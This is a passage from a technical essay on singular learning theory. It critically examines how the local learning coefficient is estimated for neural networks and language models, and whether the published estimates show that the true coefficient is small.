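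The formula follows from the volume law. If the volume of weights with excess loss $K$ below $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, then under the weighting $e^{-n\beta K}$, $K$ follows a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ therefore gives $\lambda$.

### Where β = 1/log n comes from

This argument works for any $\beta$. The choice $1/\log n$ comes from Watanabe's paper on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, which used it to estimate the free energy from a single sampling run. Let $F(\beta)=-\log\int e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$, so that $F(0)=0$ and $F(1)$ is the free energy. The derivative of $F$ is the average of $nL_n$ at inverse temperature $\beta$. The free energy is therefore the mean of that average over all $\beta$ from 0 to 1, so the average equals the free energy at some $\beta$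 in between. Since the average is about $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda/\beta$ and the free energy is about $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n$, that $\beta$ is about $1/\log n$.

A small $\beta$ also suppresses sampling noise. In a regular model with a flat prior, $\beta$ times the average rise of $nL_n$ above its value at the best population parameter $w_0$ is exactly $\frac d2-\frac\beta2\chi^2_d$. At $\beta=1$ this averages zero, which is useless as an estimate of $d/2$. At $\beta=1/\log n$ and $n=10^6$ it is only 7% too low. (Measured from the best-fitting parameter, the rise gives $d/2$ at any temperature.)

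Watanabe proved that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large $n$ if $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\log n$. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates the theorem and gives a bound on the variance. The bound is about $\lambda/(2\log n)$ at $\beta=1/\log n$ when the model contains the truth. Both results keep $d$ fixed and assume a compact parameter set, but the Gaussian pull doesn't make the set compact. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the version with the pull has the same coefficient for suitable $\gamma$, but leave the proof to future work.

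### Settings chosen by hand

Theory suggests a value only for $\beta$, so researchers choose the pull $\gamma$, the step size $\epsilon$, the chain length and the number of discarded steps themselves. In language models they usually choose $\beta$ too. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, Lau and colleagues used $\gamma=100$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and 400 steps. For ResNet18 they used $\gamma=1$, mostly with $\epsilon=2\times10^{-7}$ and 2,500 or 3,000 steps.

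Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the estimator to Pythia, a family of open language models. They set $n\beta$ to 30 and $\gamma$ to 300, and ran four chains of 100 or 200 steps. Their step size fell from $10^{-3}$ for the smallest model to $3\times10^{-6}$ for the largest.

A quadratic loss shows what these choices do. Suppose that the loss in one direction is $\frac12cw^2$. That direction contributes $1/2$ to the true $\lambda$, however small the positive curvature $c$ is. Under the pull, $w$ has variance $1/(n\beta c+\gamma)$, so its contribution to $\hat\lambda$ is

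$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta c}{n\beta c+\gamma}.$$

A direction counts almost fully toward the measured learning coefficient if its curvature is far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and hardly at all if its curvature is far below. This threshold is about 0.0002 for ResNet18 and 0.018 for the MNIST network, both with $\beta=1/\log n$, and 10 for Pythia.

A short chain lowers $\hat\lambda$ because the sampler, starting at $w^*$, needs roughly $1/(\epsilon(n\beta c+\gamma))$ steps to spread to its full width along a direction of curvature $c$. With the MNIST settings, a direction of curvature 0.01 needs about 650 steps, but the chain had 400. A strong pull towards $w^*$ also lowers $\hat\lambda$, and both effects favour the argument that small learning coefficients make the expansion valid. A step size that is too large raises $\hat\lambda$, because numerical errors push the sampler towards higher loss.

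The usual remedy is to tune the sampler settings on a model whose learning coefficient $\lambda$ is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrows down its settings by looking for values at which the estimate $\hat\lambda$ matches the known $\lambda$ of a deep linear network, which is a stack of weight matrices with no activation functions in between. This check can't be done on a nonlinear network because its $\lambda$ isn't known.

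### The published numbers

The table lists the main results. The rows on Pythia come from Urdshals and colleagues, and the others come from Lau and colleagues. An empty cell means the paper gives no number, often because it shows the estimates only as plotted curves. The sizes for ResNet18 and its dataset are the standard ones. In the first four rows, $n\beta$ is $n/\log n$.

| Network | $d$ | $n$ | $n\beta$ | $\hat\lambda$ | $\hat\lambda/(d/2)$ | $\hat\lambda/n$ |
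|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, two smallest size classes | about $10^3$ and $10^4$ | 100,000 | 8,686 | | | |
| Deep linear, four larger size classes | about $10^5$ to $10^8$ | 1,000,000 | 72,382 | | | |
| ReLU network on MNIST | 1,863,690 | 60,000 | 5,454 | about 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.017 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | about 11 million | 50,000 | 4,621 | | | |
| Two-layer attention-only transformer | 3,355,016 | 5 million sequences | | | | |
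| Pythia-14M | 14 million | | 30 | hundreds | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | | 30 | hundreds | $3\times10^{-8}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$ | |

Only the MNIST network has a number in every cell. Its $\hat\lambda$ was about 1,000 and varied little across 80 training runs with each of two optimizers. For the small transformer, Lau and colleagues say only that the estimates are a tiny fraction of the parameter count.

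### Which of these networks have more parameters than data?

The two image classifiers clearly do. The MNIST network has 31 parameters per training image and ResNet18 has about 220.

Deep linear networks with 10 or 100 million parameters also have $d>n$, but they are not short of data. Each network can only represent a single matrix, which acts on inputs with at most 3,000 coordinates, and the dataset has a million inputs. Each data point has at least 500 outputs, so even the largest networks have more observed output values than parameters.

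Whether a language model has more parameters than data depends on what counts as a data point. The theory assumes independent data points, and neighbouring tokens are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one data point. The small transformer trained on 5 million sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, and both counts exceed its 3.4 million parameters. Pythia models train on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. By step 90,000, the last checkpoint in the compression study, they have trained on about 92 million sequences, or 189 billion tokens. The number of tokens exceeds the parameter count $d$ for every model in the study, but the number of sequences is smaller than $d$ for Pythia-160M and larger models.

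The estimates for Pythia depend on neither count, because Urdshals and colleagues set the product $n\beta$ directly, to 30. With $\beta=1/\log n$ and 92 million sequences, $n\beta$ would be about 5 million. They say they avoided $\beta=1/\log n$ because it is too small for stable sampling, but $30/n$ is larger than $1/\log n$ only if $n$ is below about 150, which is closer to their minibatch of 32 sequences than to the training set. It is also unclear which $n$ applies to the small transformer. Its $\beta$ was $1/\log100$, and 100 was the minibatch size in training. If $n$ is also 100, then $n\beta$ is about 22, but if $n$ is the number of training sequences, it is about a million.

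### How much of the smallness is built into the formula?

$\hat\lambda$ is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss over the sampled networks, so a limit on that rise also limits $\hat\lambda$. A network that guesses uniformly among ten digits has a loss of $\log10\approx2.3$. If the sampled networks do no worse than guessing on average, $\hat\lambda$ for the MNIST network is at most $5{,}454\times\log10$, or about 12,600, regardless of how many parameters the network has. This bound is 1.3% of $d/2$ and 21% of $n$.

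With ten classes and $\beta=1/\log n$, the ceiling is $n\log10/\log n$, which is below $n$ for any dataset of more than ten points. So when $d$ is much larger than $n$, the estimate will be far below $d/2$, and below $n$, for almost any network. The MNIST estimate of 1,000 is still informative because it is only about 8% of the ceiling. The sampled networks' loss was only about 0.18 above the trained network's.

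The ceiling matters more for Pythia. Guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 per token, so with $n\beta=30$ the ceiling is about 325 for a model of any size. Urdshals and colleagues define $L_n$ as the usual per-token loss, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' loss is on average 3.3 per token higher than the trained model's. Language models with that much added loss are badly damaged. In their compression experiments, Urdshals and colleagues allowed an increase of 0.5. Estimates in the hundreds are not far below the ceiling, which may be why models with 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters have estimates of the same order. These estimates are therefore weak evidence that the true $\lambda$ of a large language model is in the hundreds.

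### Accuracy where the true value is known

Deep linear networks are the best test of the estimator, because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated 545 random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to a hundred million parameters, and found that $\hat\lambda$ closely followed the true values across the whole range. The estimates stayed accurate when the sampler started from trained weights instead of the true weights, even though the same data was then used for both training and estimation.

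This is impressive, but it doesn't test the case the defence depends on, because the true $\lambda$ of these networks is not always small. For example, the experiment's ranges allow a network with two 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrices. It has 8 million parameters, so $d/2$ is 4 million. Aoyagi's formula gives a $\lambda$ between 1.5 and 2 million, depending on the rank of the true matrix. That is more than a third of $d/2$ and larger than the number of data points, which is one million. The estimator may measure $\lambda$ well in deep linear networks, but that doesn't show that $\lambda$ is small in other networks.

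Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the same idea into a benchmark for samplers. They compared five algorithms on networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with 100 random problems in each size class. Every run used a million data points, $\beta=1/\log n$, $\gamma=1$ and 50,000 steps, and only the last tenth of the steps counted.

Every algorithm could reach an average error of zero at some step size. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because steps that are too small give underestimates and steps that are too large give overestimates, so the average error should cross zero somewhere in between. The range of step sizes that gave accurate estimates was widest for RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size of each weight. With plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at the step sizes where the average estimate was accurate. The two adaptive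 versions were also better at ranking networks by their true $\lambda$, though the advantage was less clear in the smallest size class.

No theorem explains why this works. The usual convergence guarantees for SGLD require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly far from the optimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with $M$ weight matrices is a polynomial of degree $2M$, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when $M \geq 2$. Older results show that simple Langevin samplers with a fixed step size can diverge on such functions. In practice, the chains seem to stay near $w^*$ long enough to be useful.

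There is less evidence for nonlinear networks. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a more rigorous sampler, which uses the full dataset and rejects bad steps, on a ReLU network with 800 weights. The estimates agreed at every dataset size tested, from 100 to 100,000, so part of the test had more weights than data points ($d>n$). This agreement shows that using minibatches adds little error. But both samplers used the same temperature and the same pull toward the trained weights, so any error from those choices would affect both.

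### How far do the estimates move?

Estimates can depend strongly on the sampler's step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD returns values orders of magnitude larger than $d/2$, the theoretical maximum. They consider this an advantage because such values are obviously wrong. AdamSGLD degrades more gradually, so its errors are harder to notice.

The temperature also affects the estimate. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger $n\beta$ makes the estimate more local and less biased but also noisier, while a value that is too small lets the sampler leave the basin around $w^*$. The bias shrinks only like $1/\log(n\beta)$. In one test case from Cai's *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026), the loss is $u^2v^2$, with $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. At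 $n\beta=10^4$ and $\gamma=1/4$, an exact calculation still gives an average $\hat\lambda$ of about 0.43, even with perfect sampling. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that estimates vary with $\beta$ in a way they don't fully understand.

The estimate also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum. Cai works out what happens if the loss is exactly linear near $w^*$, with gradient $g$. The sampler slides downhill until the pull stops it, and the formula returns

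$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The estimate is negative, and it depends on the settings as much as on the network. With the MNIST settings, a gradient of length 0.05 would give an estimate of about −740. The effect should be smaller in practice, because real losses curve upwards and short chains don't move all the way down the slope, but negative estimates do occur. Lau and colleagues removed them by hand from the ResNet18 experiments, along with chains that diverged, and report that such cases were rare.

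### Absolute values and changes

Murfet, a co-author of the estimator, doubted the absolute values of its estimates for language models, but told Filan in 2024 that he had more confidence in changes in the estimates. He called the estimator's accuracy on deep linear networks surprising, but warned that these networks are less degenerate than real ones in important ways. He said "we have basically no idea" whether the accuracy carries over to language models.

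The ResNet18 experiments support his confidence in comparisons. Lau and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower $\hat\lambda$ and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to zero. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between networks measured with the same settings.

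The compression study adds an independent check. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of a Pythia model to a limited set of values and recorded the fewest values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, with some left out of the fits, this number rose linearly with $\hat\lambda$, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Both quantities tend to rise during training, so a close fit within one training run is less surprising than it seems.

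The same study doesn't support the absolute size of the estimates. In its theory, the number of bits needed per weight grows like $\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the tolerated increase in loss. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\hat\lambda$ in the hundreds, this is about a ten-millionth of a bit for Pythia-6.9B, while the rounding scheme can't use fewer than two bits. The formula omits constants and holds only for small $\epsilon$, so the mismatch doesn't refute the estimates. Urdshals and colleagues list "unrealistic values for large networks" among the serious problems with current practice.

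Later work has also raised doubts about some changes. Cai studied an alternative estimator that uses the variance of the sampled loss instead of its mean. It needs no reference loss at $w^*$, but minibatch noise inflates it. In each of five training runs on MNIST, the uncorrected estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100. After Cai subtracted the noise, which made up 77.5% of the estimate at epoch 40, every run showed a dip followed by a rise. This noise largely cancels out in the standard estimator, which averages the loss, but a trend that repeats in every run can still be an artefact of the measurement.

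Choosing the sampler's settings is still partly a matter of judgement. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026) uses the same kind of sampler to measure a related quantity. It sweeps over step size, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ until one combination gives healthy-looking loss curves at every selected checkpoint, and it leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

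## What does an estimate measure when the network fits its training data exactly?

The learning coefficient in Watanabe's theorem is defined by the population loss, but estimates for trained networks are computed from the empirical loss. With few parameters and plenty of data, the two losses have nearly the same shape, so the distinction hardly matters. When a network has enough parameters to fit every training point, the two losses can have completely different minima.

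*The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes that the local learning coefficient is a population quantity, and that samples from the empirical loss only probe it. Lau and colleagues concede that something is lost by starting from the trained weights, because this uses the same data twice. According to *Learning coefficient estimation the details*, the noise in the empirical loss is worst where it matters most, but a small change to the method can handle it.

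### Two sets of minima

When a linear regression has one output and its inputs vary in every direction, the population loss is quadratic with a single minimum, so $\lambda=d/2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. If there are only $n<d$ data points, the training data impose $n$ equations on the $d$ weights, and the weights that fit the data exactly form a flat surface of dimension at least $d-n$. Moving along this surface changes the predictions on new inputs but not on the training data.

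*The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) describes the nonlinear case. A network with $k$ outputs must match $nk$ numbers. If $d>nk$ and the gradients of those $nk$ outputs are linearly independent, the interpolating parameters form a smooth surface of dimension $d-nk$.

Points on this surface can represent very different functions. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that perfectly memorized the same random labels differed substantially on unseen inputs. Watanabe's theorem assumes that all optimal parameters give the same distribution, which may be true of the minima of the population loss but isn't true of these minima of the empirical loss. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) points out that one has to compare predictors by their population loss when many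 of them reach nearly zero empirical loss.

The deep linear networks that Lau and colleagues used to check their estimator avoid this problem. Their labels contain essentially no noise, and the data points far outnumber the input coordinates, so only the true matrix fits the data. The empirical loss then lies between two constant multiples of the population loss, so both have the same learning coefficient. The estimator's accuracy on these networks is therefore no evidence of its accuracy on networks whose two losses have different minima.

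### The ceiling for squared loss

For squared loss, we can work out what the estimator returns at an interpolating solution. Let $F(w)$ be the list of all $nk$ training outputs and $y$ the list of labels. With unit noise variance, and leaving out a constant,

$$nL_n(w)=\tfrac12\lVert F(w)-y\rVert^2.$$

Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $F$, the $nk \times d$ matrix of derivatives of every training output with respect to every weight. Suppose that $F(w^*)=y$ and that $J$ has constant rank $s$ near $w^*$.

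1. By the constant rank theorem of calculus, there are smooth local coordinates in which $F$ depends on only $s$ of the $d$ coordinates. Call these $u$, with $u=0$ at $w^*$.
2. The loss is zero at $u=0$, and any small change in $u$ changes some training output to first order. To leading order, $nL_n$ is therefore a quadratic bowl in $u$, and it is completely flat in the other $d-s$ coordinates.
3. The volume of parameters with empirical loss below $\varepsilon$ is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{s/2}$. If the sampler equilibrates and stays near $w^*$, $\hat\lambda$ tends to $s/2$ as $n\beta$ grows.

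Since $J$ has only $nk$ rows, $s$ is at most $nk$, and the limit is at most $nk/2$. This argument doesn't use the population loss, and it assumes only that the network fits the labels, so the same bound holds when the network fits random labels.

For a network with $d=10$ million, $n=50{,}000$ and $k=1$, the ceiling is 25,000, while $d/2$ is 5 million. An estimate of 25,000 would be just half the number of equations the data impose, so it wouldn't be evidence of low complexity, even though it's only half a percent of $d/2$. If the network is the linear regression above, the true $\lambda$ is 5 million, at least 200 times any estimate.

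With noisy real-valued labels, the limit usually equals the ceiling. If the activation function is smooth, Sard's theorem implies that for almost every list of labels, $J$ has full rank $nk$ at every interpolating parameter. If the noise also has a continuous distribution, the limit is exactly $nk/2$ with probability one. Two networks with different architectures that interpolate the same noisy data therefore have the same limit, even if their population learning coefficients differ.

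The estimate can also be far too large. For example, a network with 99 inputs, 3,000 hidden units with the smooth, bounded activation $\tanh$, no biases and one output has $d=300{,}000$ parameters. If the true function is zero, making all 3,000 outgoing weights small is enough to bring the network close to it, so the population $\lambda$ is at most 1,500. But if the network fits 50,000 noisy labels exactly, $\hat\lambda$ tends to 25,000. The two values apply to different points in weight space, because the interpolating network isn't at a minimum of the population loss.

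### Where the derivation stops

The upper bound of $nk/2$ on the volume exponent can fail at points where the rank of $J$ drops. Suppose a model computes $f(x)=(w_1^2+\dots+w_{100}^2)\,x$ and the only data point is $x=1$, $y=0$. The only interpolating solution is $w=0$, where every derivative is zero. The loss grows as the fourth power of the distance from that point, so the volume exponent is $100/4=25$, while $nk/2$ is $1/2$. Sard's theorem implies that such cases are exceptional when labels are real-valued and noisy, but they can occur when labels are noise-free or discrete.

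Once a classifier labels every training point correctly, scaling up its outputs keeps lowering the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. Hodgkinson and colleagues leave this case out of their theory because an interpolating classifier is defined by inequalities rather than equations. If $n\beta$ grows while the pull towards $w^*$ stays fixed, the sampler eventually reaches weights with lower loss than the trained ones, and $\hat\lambda$ turns negative. This effect can be small at realistic settings. Since the loss is never negative, $\hat\lambda$ can't fall below $-n\beta L_n(w^*)$, which is about −5 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 if its training loss is 0.001.

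Published estimates also use a moderate $n\beta$, so they don't reach the limit. For a linear model that interpolates its data, adding up the earlier formula for a single direction gives the exact value,

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{s}\frac{n\beta c_j}{n\beta c_j+\gamma},$$

where $c_1,\dots,c_s$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of $J^\top J/n$, the curvatures of the empirical loss. Each term is less than one, so the ceiling holds at every temperature. In a nonlinear network, the sampler can wander far enough for the quadratic approximation to break down, and then nothing guarantees that $\hat\lambda$ stays below $nk/2$.

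For the image classifiers measured so far, the earlier ceiling, based on the loss of random guessing, is tighter than $nk/2$. For ResNet18 it is about 10,600, compared with $nk/2=250{,}000$. In Lau and colleagues' experiments with varied momentum, the plotted estimates run from roughly 1,000 to 7,000. The highest are about two-thirds of the 10,600 that the estimator would return if the sampled networks did no better than guessing.

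### What a low estimate still tells us

In the linear formula, an estimate far below the ceiling means that most of the curvatures $c_j$ are small compared with $\gamma/(n\beta)$, so only a few combinations of the training outputs respond strongly when the weights move. How many do so depends on the architecture, the data and the solution that training found, so the estimate can differ between two networks that both have zero training loss. This is consistent with the ResNet18 experiments, where lower estimates were associated with higher test accuracy.

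Random labels are a good test of whether a low estimate shows that the network has learned something simple about the world, because they leave nothing to learn. In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) trained a ReLU network with 883 weights on 300 random inputs, each randomly assigned one of three classes. Once the network fitted the labels perfectly, they added noise to the weights and measured how much the loss rose. This is essentially Lau and colleagues' method without minibatches or the pull toward the trained weights.

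Jules and colleagues found about 20 to 60 constrained directions, a count equal to twice $\hat\lambda$. This puts $\hat\lambda$ at about 10 to 30, which is 2 to 7% of $d/2$ and 3 to 10% of $n$. These low values didn't come from a high temperature. Their sampler was unstable in some runs at an $n\beta$ as low as 20,000, while $\beta=1/\log n$ would give an $n\beta$ of only 53.

Jules and colleagues suggest that the network classifies most training points by a wide margin, so small changes to the weights barely affect the loss on them. A few points near the decision boundary account for nearly all of the rise in loss, and the number of constrained directions closely follows the number of such points. The loss fluctuates as it would in a quadratic bowl, but the measured curvatures grow in proportion to the temperature, whereas in a true quadratic bowl they would be constant. They attribute this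 to the exponential shape of cross-entropy near its minimum.

A network that has only memorized random labels can therefore have a $\hat\lambda$ far below both $d/2$ and $n$. Putting that $\hat\lambda$ into Watanabe's formula for prediction would give an excess population loss of $\hat\lambda/n$, or 0.03 to 0.10. The best possible predictor for these labels gives each class a probability of one third. A network that gives one class 99% on every fresh input, and splits the rest evenly, has an excess loss of about 2.4. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the memorizing network isn't near a minimum of the population loss, but it means we can't conclude from a low $\hat\lambda$ that the theorem applies.

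This was a tiny network, and its $\hat\lambda$ is a larger share of $d/2$ than the 0.1% measured for the MNIST network. A better test would train one large architecture on real labels and on random labels, then compare the estimates at the same sampler settings. Changes within a single training run are harder to interpret. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reports that the estimates change when a small network moves from memorizing sums to generalizing, but a commenter replied that the rise in the estimates might only reflect the falling training loss.

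### What the Hessian can and cannot settle

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, offers a different way to check the size of $\lambda$. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that if the loss is analytic and $w_0$ is a local minimum of the population loss,

$$\lambda(w_0)\ge\frac r2,$$

where $r$ is the rank of the population Hessian at $w_0$. They choose coordinates in which the excess loss is $\lVert u\rVert^2$, with $r$ coordinates in $u$, plus a non-negative function of the remaining coordinates $v$. The extra function can only shrink the near-optimal set. The volume therefore shrinks at least as fast as it would for $\lVert u\rVert^2$ alone, which has exponent $r/2$.

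The same coordinates give an upper bound. The function of $v$ has zero second derivatives at the minimum, and its third-order part must vanish too, or the function would be negative on one side. So it grows at most like $\lVert v\rVert^4$. Each of the $d-r$ directions with a zero eigenvalue then adds at most $1/4$ to the exponent, and

$$\frac r2\le\lambda(w_0)\le\frac r2+\frac{d-r}4.$$

One of Muta and Imaizumi's examples is a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, so it has 26 parameters. The true matrix has rank one. At a minimum where the second hidden unit has no incoming or outgoing weights, the Hessian has rank 12. The bounds on the learning coefficient are 6 and 9.5, and its exact value is 7.

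Their numerical tests each used a known population minimum, and none involved a network that had interpolated its training data. For linear networks, they computed the population loss exactly. For small networks with three inputs and GELU activations, a smooth relative of ReLU, they set the weights by hand so that the output was zero, which was also the true function. They then approximated the population loss with 1,024 fresh inputs. The estimated $2\lambda$ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. They couldn't determine the exact rank because the eigenvalues fell gradually towards zero. The results for ReLU networks, which aren't analytic, didn't clearly support the claim.

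With a large trained network, finite data can support only the lower of the two bounds on $\lambda$. For squared loss, the population Hessian at a minimum that represents the true function is the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ over all inputs, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the network has $k$ outputs, the average over $n$ sampled inputs has rank at most $nk$, and its rank can't exceed that of the population average. A sample can therefore give a lower bound on $\lambda$, but it can't show that a population eigenvalue is zero, because a change to the weights that doesn't affect the output on any sampled input might affect it on the next one. With 50,000 inputs, one output and 10 million weights, at least 9.95 million eigenvalues of the sample average are zero, regardless of the population Hessian.

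Even knowing the population Hessian exactly wouldn't confirm the small values of $\lambda$ on which the defence depends. Counting its zero eigenvalues gives an upper bound on $\lambda$ that is never below $d/4$, which is 2.5 million in this example. When $d$ is more than four times $n$, this bound can't show that $\lambda$ is less than $n$.

The lower bound could even show that $\lambda$ is large, but this would weaken the defence less than it might seem, because an eigenvalue of $10^{-12}$ counts fully towards the rank even though its effect on the loss can't be detected with 50,000 data points unless the weights move very far. The defence could instead use the number of directions whose effects are detectable, but that number depends on $n$, so it isn't the $\lambda$ in the theorem.

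### Which premises the measurements support

One way around the gap between the two losses is to use held-out data. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, trained networks on subsets of different sizes and measured how fast the test loss $U$ fell. They define the learning capacity as

$$C(n)=-n^2\,\frac{dU}{dn}.$$

If the test loss were a constant plus $\lambda/n$, $C$ would equal $\lambda$. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the estimated $C$ is about 5,800 for a Wide-ResNet with 298,542 weights and 4,600 for a smaller convolutional network with 262,238. These values are 3 to 4% of $d/2$ and 9 to 12% of $n$, and both networks have at least five times as many parameters as images. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the estimate was 609, with an uncertainty of 560.

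$C$ did not have to be well below $n$. If the Wide-ResNet's test loss starts at the level of guessing and falls ever more slowly, $C$ could be as large as 94,000. The much smaller estimate is therefore good evidence that the test loss responds to new data as if only a few thousand directions mattered. But Chen and colleagues used ordinary training rather than Bayesian averaging, and they found that $C$ depends on the sample size, so its value at 50,000 images is not the limit that defines $\lambda$.

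The measurements support a practical form of the rescue argument's first premise, which is that most directions in a trained network's weight space barely affect the loss on the data at hand. They don't establish that the population $\lambda$ is far below $d/2$ and $n$. For squared loss with one output, an interpolating network's $\hat\lambda$ tends to at most $n/2$, so it comes out below both $d/2$ and $n$ even if the population $\lambda$ is in the millions. The estimates also don't support the missing step, that the size of the remainder depends on $\lambda$ and not on $d$, because none of them measures the remainder.

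## Where does the number of parameters enter the remainder?

Estimates of $\lambda$ don't measure the remainder, but Watanabe's proof gives a formula for it. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, writes the last step of that proof as

$$e^{-(F_n-nL_n(w_0))}=\frac{(\log n)^{m-1}}{n^{\lambda}}\left[\int du^*\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda-1}e^{-t+\sqrt t\,\xi_n(u)}\,dt+o_p(1)\right].$$

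The factor in front produces the $\log n$ and $\log\log n$ terms, so the remainder is minus the logarithm of the bracket. The coordinates $u$ come from the resolution of singularities. The measure $du^*$ is supported on the most degenerate optimal parameters and includes the prior, the change of volume between the two coordinate systems, and a factor $1/(m-1)!$. Sampling noise enters through the random function $\xi_n$. The $o_p(1)$ term goes to zero in probability as $n$ grows with $d$ fixed. The number of parameters can affect the total mass of $du^*$, the size of $\xi_n$, how fast the $o_p(1)$ term goes to zero, and the multiplicity $m$.

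### The constant

Without sampling noise, the bracket tends to a constant. Suppose the optimal parameters form a smooth surface $W_0$, with $r$ constrained directions across it. Approximating $K$ by a quadratic in those directions gives a remainder of

$$C=-\log\int_{W_0}\frac{\varphi(w)}{\sqrt{\det Q(w)}}\,dw-\frac r2\log2\pi,$$

where $Q(w)$ is the $r\times r$ matrix of second derivatives of $K$ across the surface. Each part of the surface counts in proportion to its prior density, and counts less where the loss rises steeply. The learning coefficient is $r/2$. The integral runs over the other $d-r$ dimensions, and each of them can change it.

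In the $a\cdot b$ model with unit-variance weights, this constant grew only like $\frac12\log H$, but it can grow much faster. One example is a chain that multiplies its input by a number $t$ and then by $M$ gains $a_1,\dots,a_M$. The prior on $t$ is uniform from −1 to 1, and the prior on each gain is uniform from 1 to 3. The true function is zero, and the input and noise variances are one. Then $K=\frac12t^2a_1^2\cdots a_M^2$, which vanishes only at $t=0$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$ for every $M$. The constant contains $-\log$ of the prior average of $1/(a_1\cdots a_M)$, which is about $0.60M$. With $M=1{,}000$ and $n=500$, the $\log n$ term is 3.1 and the constant is about 599. The constant has already reached its limit at this sample size, so more data would not shrink it.

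Symmetry lowers the constant instead. If an isolated solution uses all $H$ hidden units, relabelling the units gives $H!$ copies of it. The integral includes every copy, which lowers the constant by $\log H!$, or about 5,900 for 1,000 hidden units.

Murfet told Filan that the constant was not negligible in his group's toy model of superposition. We can check this against the figures in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023). The network has 18 parameters and compresses six inputs into two hidden units. In one solution, the weight vectors of five inputs form a regular pentagon. In another, all six form a hexagon, which has a lower loss but a higher learning coefficient. The posterior should therefore favour the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when they are plentiful.

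| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| Local learning coefficient | 7 | 8.5 |
| Constant from the prior | 3.62 | 6.38 |

With these constants, the two free energies cross at $n=601$. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, the switch happened between 600 and 700. Without the constants, the same equation gives a crossing at about 445, so the $\log n$ terms alone are not enough to predict the switch. For another transition, from a square to the pentagon, they report a predicted crossing at 380 with the constants and 327 without.

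Chen and colleagues conclude that where the crossing falls depends mainly on the differences in loss and $\lambda$, but that the constants can matter significantly. Their constants include only the prior's contribution, which is half the squared length of the weight vector under their standard Gaussian prior, and leave out curvature. The pentagon's value for this contribution is a lower bound, because one of its biases can be any negative number.

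This experiment had far more data than parameters. In a larger network, the prior's contribution is a sum over more weights, so the difference in this sum between two solutions can grow with the number of weights in which they differ. Murfet speculated to Filan that if one treats the distribution of initial weights as the prior, the constant might explain why the scale of those weights affects what a network learns.

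### Later terms in the series

The $o_p(1)$ term contains an infinite series. The zeta function $\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\varphi(w)\,dw$ has poles at negative numbers $-\lambda_1,-\lambda_2,\dots$, where $\lambda_1$ is the learning coefficient and the others are larger. Watanabe uses these poles to expand the distribution of $K$ near zero. Without sampling noise, each pole contributes a term $c_jn^{-\lambda_j}$ to the marginal likelihood, with extra powers of $\log n$ if the pole has order above one. The free energy expansion keeps only the leading term of the first pole, which dominates when $n$ is large enough because the other terms shrink faster. How large $n$ must be depends on the coefficients $c_j$.

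Suppose two regions of parameter space contain equally good solutions. The simpler region has the smaller exponent, $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$, but takes up a tiny share of the prior:

$$Z=c_1n^{-\lambda_1}+c_2n^{-\lambda_2},\qquad \frac{c_1}{c_2}=e^{-\alpha d}.$$

The simpler region contributes more only if $n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}>e^{\alpha d}$, which means

$$\log n>\frac{\alpha d}{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}.$$

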